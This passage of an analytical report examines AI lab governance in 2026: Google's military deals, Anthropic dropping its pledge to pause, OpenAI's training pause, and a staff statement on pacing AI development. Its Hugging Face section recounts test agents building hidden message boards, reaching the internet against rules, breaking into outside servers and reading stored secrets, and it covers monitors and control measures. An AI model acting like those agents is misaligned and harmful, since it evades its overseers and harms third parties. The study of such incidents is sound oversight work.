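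| Government threats | None reported | Government punished Anthropic the same day | Anthropic fighting its designation in court |
| Rivals ready to take the work | Amazon and Microsoft | xAI, possibly Google | OpenAI and xAI |
| Outcome | Google let the contract end | OpenAI signed, then tightened the surveillance wording | Google signed |

Google had less than half as many employees in 2018 as it does now, so the 4,000 signers were around 5% of its staff. They would be 2% of today's staff, which is still several times the share that signed in April 2026.

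The low numbers were partly a result of secrecy. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal or the letter, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. Leadership could therefore sign the deal before most employees had heard of it. In 2018, by contrast, staff had months to organise against a contract that everyone knew about, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire.

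Employees also had less bargaining power. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, and the DeepMind researcher thought automation had made protest harder. Petitions depend on ordinary engineers, who were more affected than stars like Dean, whom rivals would have liked to hire.

Money explains little of the difference between Google's decisions in 2018 and 2026. The 2025 contract's stated value was less in total than Google had expected Maven to bring in each year, although the classified work may prove far more valuable. Competition doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Amazon and Microsoft were willing to do the work in 2018. By April 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so Google could present the terms as normal for the industry.

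Government threats were probably the biggest difference between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 Google risked losing a customer. By 2026 it had a much larger business to lose, and it had seen the government cancel Anthropic's contracts and try to scare off Anthropic's other customers. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the designation stood, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. Google had much less to fear from a petition signed by 0.3% of its staff.

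Turner concluded that people should "stop telling ourselves that a seat at the table works". That is a fair verdict on the 2026 petitions, but Google did turn down one weapons project that year. On 11 February, two weeks before the open letter, it withdrew from the drone swarm contest that Anthropic had also entered, even though its proposal was among those that had advanced. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Someone inside Google may therefore have stopped it from building a weapon without a petition, though outsiders do not know who took part in the review or what persuaded them.

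## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. If risk-aware staff can hold any lab to a safety promise that requires sacrifice, they should be able to do it at Anthropic. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe build its models as well as test them, and its leaders say they share the worry. At Google and OpenAI, by contrast, the staff who signed petitions in 2026 were a small minority trying to persuade leaders with other priorities.

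### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place before going further. If its models' capabilities outpaced its protections, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

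Suppose Anthropic had trained a model that could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent, and its filters let a third of such requests through. The policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back until the filters worked, even if OpenAI was about to release something similar.

Anthropic could get out of the promise by revising the policy with its board's approval or by using an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out that Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

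Some staff said little about the exceptions when they talked to outsiders. In one online exchange, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety methods, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers, a level of protection he thought was plainly unachievable.

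Habryka is a longstanding critic of Anthropic, but Drake Thomas, who works there, largely supports his account. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Thomas said that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement. He also accepted that talk about the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

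After the policy changed, Hubinger defended his reply by saying that he had been explaining the conditions for a pause, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone who asks when a company would "actually pause" wants to know what it will do, and a full answer would have mentioned that leadership could rewrite the conditions. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its estimate was about zero.

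### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of Anthropic's old promises are now only recommendations to the industry.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the models | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
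| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Theft of models by states | Stronger security promised for more capable models | Stronger security recommended to the industry |
| Models that can do AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable | Pursue published research and security goals, at a higher threshold |
| A rival has better safeguards | No promise to match them | Make a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |
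| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The other is when every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

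The main additions are the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on, but the company said when it announced the policy that these are not "hard commitments" (Anthropic, 2026).

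### Leadership's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that promising to stop alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn. Anthropic added that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that some of the protections it would need for future models might be impossible without government help. It cited a RAND report that says nobody can currently secure a model well enough to stop the most capable states from stealing it.

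Anthropic's other reason was that its tests had not produced clear results. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments into acting. By 2026 it admitted that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

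The fullest defence is by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the promise to pause was distorting the company's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, which would have been enormously damaging to the business and, he thought, of little benefit to anyone else. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous, and he thinks pausing then would mostly look like raising a false alarm. He felt great pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds. He doesn't think this led the company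 to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is a strong argument against the old policy, because a company that would lose billions of dollars by reporting danger has good reason not to find any. But the promise was meant to apply even when pausing was expensive, since a promise to pause only when it was cheap would add little to what the company would do anyway. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let someone outside the company judge the danger. Karnofsky replies that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do this, and that Anthropic is still experimenting with outside review.

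Williams and Freund did not help write the policy, and their first reaction was negative. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came round to the new version because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier lab explained its decisions in such a structured way. But they noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself, and that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

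Mowshowitz is harsher about the broken promise but agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it early. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable. Both complain that people chose jobs and supported the company because they believed the promise.

### What the old policy gave staff

Before Anthropic dropped the promise, the RSP had given worried employees a commitment they could cite. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defences against jailbreaks aimed at getting help with biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers to screen requests and answers, largely because the policy required something of the kind. Making the classifiers work then required help from engineers who ran the product, staff who handled complaints about blocked requests, and partners who sold the models on other platforms. Many of these people were busy and had their own views on what was dangerous. He thinks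 they cooperated because everyone knew that leadership had publicly committed the company to the goal.

The reporting requirements helped too. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on how its ASL-3 protections worked. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues have often objected that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This objection lets an engineer win an argument about a routine technical choice without persuading anyone that AI might cause a catastrophe.

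Karnofsky has an interest in showing that the policy he worked on was useful, and he isn't sure that the classifiers were worth the effort. Outside researchers later found a way past the biology classifiers that took roughly 40 hours of work, and reported it so that it could be fixed. Still, his account includes details that a press release would leave out, and it supports the idea that safety-minded staff get more done when leadership has already committed in writing. He expects the Roadmap to have a similar effect, because managers will be embarrassed to miss a public goal. Some of his colleagues doubted that it would be as powerful without the threat of a pause.

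### What staff did about the change

Staff had plenty of warning. Thomas said employees could discuss something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that near-final drafts were widely available to them for at least three months before the release. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025 and showed previews to people who gave private feedback. Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, read an early draft. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that the change showed Anthropic going into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

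The employees who spoke publicly mostly supported the new policy. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher, endorsed a statement that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024 but were no longer plausible. He said the company had misjudged how the politics would turn out, "which is sad". Thomas felt something like grief for the original policy. He thought the new one was better, though he had three significant complaints about it, which he did not list.

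One employee had publicly listed what would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. When outsiders asked whether version 3.0 qualified, the employee answered that changing a policy is completely different from violating it, and that following the old one would not have led to good outcomes. Critics replied that the list also included misleading the public, and that many people had plainly been misled. The exchange shows that it is hard to protect a policy by threatening to quit if the company breaks it, because leadership can usually change the policy first.

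Karnofsky mentions internal debate but does not say who opposed the change, how many did, or whether any of them worked on capabilities. Neither he nor Thomas describes leadership rewriting a passage because staff objected. They also do not mention a petition or a resignation over the policy, but neither set out to record such things, and an employee could have left without giving a reason. The board approved the change only shortly before its release, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what any of the directors had asked to change.

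Karnofsky had the clearest influence of any single employee. Because he believes AI could cause a catastrophe, he spent a year trying to change an important executive decision. He succeeded, but the change he sought was to remove the promise to pause. He is also far from an ordinary employee, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Nor was he capabilities staff, since his job was to improve the safety policy.

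Colleagues who liked the old promise may have slowed Karnofsky down. He called the revision a "very long and effortful process" and wants somewhat less friction next time. Some of that friction probably came from staff, but he does not say how much, and writing a new kind of risk report would have taken months in any case. Leadership would probably have dropped the promise eventually whatever staff did, because its main reason for doing so was competition. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

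### Persuaded, deferential or quietly influential

One explanation for the lack of visible protest is that leadership persuaded the staff. This fits what Bowman and Thomas said, and it is plausible because Williams and Freund, who did not work at Anthropic, were also persuaded after studying the policy. Someone can be very worried about AI and still think that a careful lab should not stop while careless ones continue. If most of Anthropic's staff think so, they agree with leadership rather than failing to restrain it. But employees who agree with a decision are much more likely to defend it in public than those who don't, so a few supportive statements are weak evidence of what most staff think.

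Staff may instead have deferred to leaders they trusted. Many are engineers who work on training runs and know little about what Congress might pass or how rivals would react to a pause. If Amodei and Karnofsky told them that a pause would achieve nothing, they had little basis for judging that claim. Habryka, more cynically, thinks senior staff gained a great deal from the promise because it made working at Anthropic respectable among people who feared AI, and then kept their jobs and valuable shares when Anthropic dropped it.

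Or staff may have won concessions that outsiders cannot see. The new policy keeps a promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and it gives employees the Risk Reports without cuts. Worried staff could well have insisted on either provision. The drafts were open for three months, so it would be odd if nobody had changed anything. But leadership could equally have written both provisions itself, and no one has published the drafts.

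Persuasion is probably the largest part of the explanation, since the argument for the change convinced several people with no stake in it. Deference could still have played a part, because people find arguments more convincing when they come from leaders they like. Staff may also have had some hidden influence, but it did not save the promise. Under any of these explanations, a workforce full of risk-aware people did not stop leadership from dropping the commitment that mattered most to outsiders who feared catastrophe.

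### Whether staff can hold leadership to account

Some people used to defend working at Anthropic by arguing that its technical staff would notice if the company went badly wrong, and would quit or speak out. Critics doubt that these staff would notice. A researcher who hears that the company is lobbying against a safety law may feel disappointed, but then decide that policy is complicated and the policy team must understand it better. One former Anthropic researcher responded similarly to questions about the company's lobbying, saying that policy wasn't their area and that they had heard only bits of gossip. Another critic had heard from a surprising number of people in AI policy organisations that Anthropic's policy work was mostly unhelpful, while safety researchers assumed it was good.

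Before version 3.0 of the RSP, one critic urged Anthropic's leadership to tell staff how likely it was to abandon the policy if staying competitive required it. An honest answer in 2024 would have helped employees decide whether to stay, and given them less reason to assure outsiders that the company would pause.

Employees reply that Anthropic is unusually open internally. One said that staff normally raise safety concerns in Slack channels that colleagues can read, and that they would feel comfortable taking a complaint to Dario or Daniela Amodei in person. Others have described Amodei answering hard questions from staff in meetings. Thomas's account of the open drafts supports them. But staff who can read a draft can't necessarily block it, and they may feel comfortable complaining because complaints rarely threaten anyone.

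Staff can also report breaches of the RSP anonymously through a platform run by another company, even after leaving Anthropic, and then exchange messages about the report without giving their names. Reports used to go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anyone who did not trust that officer could instead report to the board through Daniela Amodei. Outsiders pointed out that this would be awkward for anyone with a complaint about her brother Dario, the CEO, and the employee who had described the system agreed to suggest adding another director.

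In version 3.0 Anthropic promises to let staff choose who receives their reports, and one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them and update the board every quarter. It promises not to use exit agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Anthropic had previously used secret non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and stopped after the scandal over OpenAI's clauses.

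These protections would help an engineer who discovered that the company had skipped a required test, but they would not have helped anyone who wanted to keep the promise to pause, because dropping it through the proper procedure was not a breach. When a company makes fewer promises, its staff also have fewer possible breaches to report.

Version 3.0 does give staff better information. Most employees will see the full Risk Reports, so they can compare what leadership knows with what it tells the public. If Anthropic hid an alarming test result, hundreds of people might notice. This answers part of the critics' argument about technical risks, but the policy does much less to inform staff about lobbying or investors, where the critics thought they knew least.

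### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main formal check on its leaders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to represent humanity's long-term interests rather than shareholders' interests. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint a majority of the company's directors. The board must consult the trustees before it changes the RSP, and under version 3.0 both the board and the trustees must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

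Before version 3.0, critics complained that the trustees had been slow to appoint directors, lacked technical expertise in AI and depended on Anthropic's leaders for information. An employee answered that the trust's legal power was real, that finding good directors takes time, and that the trustees are a backstop and don't manage the company day to day. Both sides may be right, since trustees who serve as a backstop can look inactive until they need to step in. The trustees did not prevent the change to the RSP, but they may have agreed with it.

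OpenAI's board also had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it did so in November 2023, the staff threatened to leave with him and most of the directors lost their seats. Similarly, if Anthropic's board removed Amodei over safety and most of the engineers said they would follow him to a new company, the directors might have to take him back, whatever rights the trust's shares gave it.

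One critic therefore proposed that Amodei tell his staff, clearly and in advance, that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not help anyone undermine the board's power. The critic doubted that he had already done this. Outsiders could not check a private statement, but it would still constrain him because much of his power comes from his employees' loyalty. Staff could also promise one another not to help undermine the board, without waiting for him.

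The proposal would be easy to adopt and addresses the weakness that OpenAI's directors discovered too late. But nobody could enforce the promise, and after version 3.0 people have good reason to wonder how long it would last. It could also backfire if the board were reckless. If investors won over the directors, who then removed a cautious chief executive to speed up a release, the staff would already have promised not to use their strongest protest, threatening to leave together. Employees could avoid this by promising only to stay out of any campaign to reverse a dismissal until the directors had explained their reasons, which OpenAI's staff never heard before they signed.

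## The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's training pause in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and let the tests continue. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company then paused part of its training, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause.

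### The signs that staff saw

The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one of the tests, ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through a task over many steps using software tools. It gave them weaker safeguards than its products have, to learn what they could do. The agents were not meant to reach the internet or, in most cases, to contact one another.

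During training in mid-May, an agent left a note for other agents on a server that distributed software packages, and agents gradually began using the server as a message board. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

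A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders in charge of this response didn't know the board existed. By 8 July the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

Between 10 and 13 July, AI agents looking for the answers to their test broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

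Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests. On 20 July they connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, and the company disclosed the connection on 21 July.

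### Why the first alert did not stop the test

Stopping an evaluation is a routine technical choice, and the on-call staff evidently could have stopped this one on 27 June. They had worked out what was happening but mistakenly thought it didn't matter much. That mistake was easy to make, because a model that attacks systems during a hacking test looks much like one doing its assigned task.

OpenAI has not said who was on call, whether they worked on security, safety or capabilities, or what they believed about AI risk. A risk-aware engineer might have been quicker to worry about agents coordinating through a channel nobody had given them, since researchers who fear loss of control have warned about this kind of behaviour for years. That is a reasonable argument for having such people on call, although OpenAI already employed many of them in June 2026 and the alert still didn't stop anything.

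The late May sighting was a different kind of failure, because somebody noticed but the information never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI conceded that it had been weak at escalating early warnings and said some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Even a very worried employee can have no effect if the concern stays inside one team.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have been enough, either. Staff intervened much more forcefully on 5 July, but the agents were back online within three days because nobody in charge understood what they had been doing. A halt would have helped if staff had used it to investigate. It would also have cost little compared with what followed. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

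OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

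Staff elsewhere reacted faster once they knew what to look for. By 28 July, the industry had been reading about the Hugging Face breach for a week. That day, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, detected unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

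OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to a serious security alert, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June would have struggled to justify their decision, because the activity they found was real.

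The rule should make it easier for a nervous engineer to halt an expensive run, because she would only be following instructions. It also makes her views about AI risk matter less. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut activity down without a human decision.

### What OpenAI paused

After discovering the breach, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the affected projects one by one.

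OpenAI disclosed the larger measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers did smaller runs and looked for better evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other research projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Product work and most research continued.

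OpenAI gave a second reason for the slowdown besides the breach. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level is set out in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards they require. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay to Astra's release the same day.

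OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After the breach, leadership was evidently willing to devote substantial computing power to safeguards, as it had not been when the Superalignment team asked for chips.

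On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Training of a stronger model had thus resumed less than six weeks after the company learned of the breach. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

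OpenAI had some evidence for going ahead. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough, so readers have to trust the company.

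### What caused the pause

The breach was probably the main cause of the pause. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and presented them as a response to increasingly capable models in general, but the timing suggests otherwise. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it must have begun by about 4 August, three days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. That formal finding came too late to start the pause, though early test results for Astra may have added to the alarm.

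Much of OpenAI's response, such as locking down its network, would have made sense even to a company with no interest in catastrophic risk, because the agents had broken into OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. They read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and got administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

The written framework mattered less than it was meant to. According to Forlini, it had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. On 25 July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that outside experts thought the models behind the breach might already have crossed that line. OpenAI did not put them in that category, and Astra became the first model it labelled Critical. Such a threshold takes effect only when the company decides a model has crossed it, and the company also decides when its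 safeguards allow work to resume. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's status, the largest run had been going for four days.

Still, the framework gave OpenAI a category for Astra and a public standard to meet before releasing it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, said the slowdown broadly fitted the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that had been largely theoretical in 2023.

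OpenAI still had a written commitment to pause and did so, while Anthropic, which had dropped its general promise, argued that month in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The commitments may not explain the difference, because OpenAI had also just had the more alarming accident. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests too, but in those cases the company had given them internet access by mistake. OpenAI's pause is more useful for checking what Anthropic's leaders said in February, that stopping alone would be futile. OpenAI slowed down alone and still released its model, so a lab can evidently manage a brief, partial pause, although this is little evidence about a pause of a year.

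OpenAI faced growing outside pressure before the pause. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding an explanation of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington in the last week of July to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. Because OpenAI was asking officials for permission to move fast, it had good reason to look careful. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in the last week of August, after the company had announced the pause and too late to have influenced that decision.

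The evidence for staff influence is weaker. Nobody has publicly described an employee asking for the pause and leadership agreeing to it. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a July statement, Pacing the Frontier, and the company used the statement's language when it called the slowdown "pacing". After OpenAI dismissed them in October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Jasmine Wang, a safety employee, had coined the term. Leadership had therefore been listening to its staff, but adopting employees' language is much easier than adopting the policy they want.

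Fear of losing people may have done more to bring about the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, along with Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman's explanation is plausible, but he is an outsider, and Altman gave a different reason, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

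Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, best fits the claim about risk-aware capabilities staff. He helped present the pause to reporters and said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" it understood what its models could do. If he pressed for the pause and Altman would otherwise have kept training, this would be a clear case of a capabilities researcher's concern about risk changing an executive decision. However, no public account identifies who proposed the pause, and Pachocki is himself part of OpenAI's leadership.

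Staff influence is most plausible in the parts of the response that went beyond security. OpenAI also held back its largest run until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour, and moved staff onto safety and alignment work. A company that only wanted to avoid another break-in could have fixed its network and resumed training. OpenAI could respond quickly because its researchers had spent years developing chain-of-thought monitors and alignment tests. Without these tools, leadership might have had little idea what evidence to ask for. Safety staff probably deserve most of the credit for that preparation, but the company used their tools on the tests that needed them only after an accident.

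### The promise to outside evaluators

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic, so that example probably mattered at least as much as anything his own staff said. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partners and set no terms. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company extended that monitoring.

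OpenAI set out the terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

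This is far more access than outsiders had in June, but less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the breach investigation, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

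The limits on conversation matter most for staff. Suppose another team notices something odd, as one did in late May, and its managers don't see why it matters. An engineer on that team could approach Apollo, but unless OpenAI had approved her in advance, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing it with her properly. Apollo could not publish what she said unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo established it independently.

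## Pacing the Frontier: a staff statement that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a statement calling for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. Their concern was much closer to fear of catastrophe than anything in the military petitions, and many of the signers build models. But several signers ran the companies or their research, and the statement was addressed to the US government rather than to their employers.

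### What the signers wanted

The signers were worried about automated AI research. If models do most of the work of designing and training their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and people might not have time to check one model before it helps build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them.

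The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to train less, release later or stop anything.

Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable models improve, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is the extreme case, in which training stops. A milder version might cap the computing power a lab's models can use to design their successors, and raise the cap as safety tests improve. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so.

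The signers wanted verification tools before any cap, because a cap would be useless if nobody could check it. One candidate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, MIRI researchers found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a lab reports enough about how it ran them. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and catch a false declaration.

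The modest wording attracted people who disagreed with one another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted labs to coordinate to slow it down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). CBS News nevertheless ran the headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

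Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but thought it badly understated the danger, and called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the merits but thought, probably correctly, that the word "stop" would have led many people not to sign. With the milder wording, a signature shows only that the signer wanted the option of slowing down, which someone could want while hoping that nobody ever uses it.

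### Who signed

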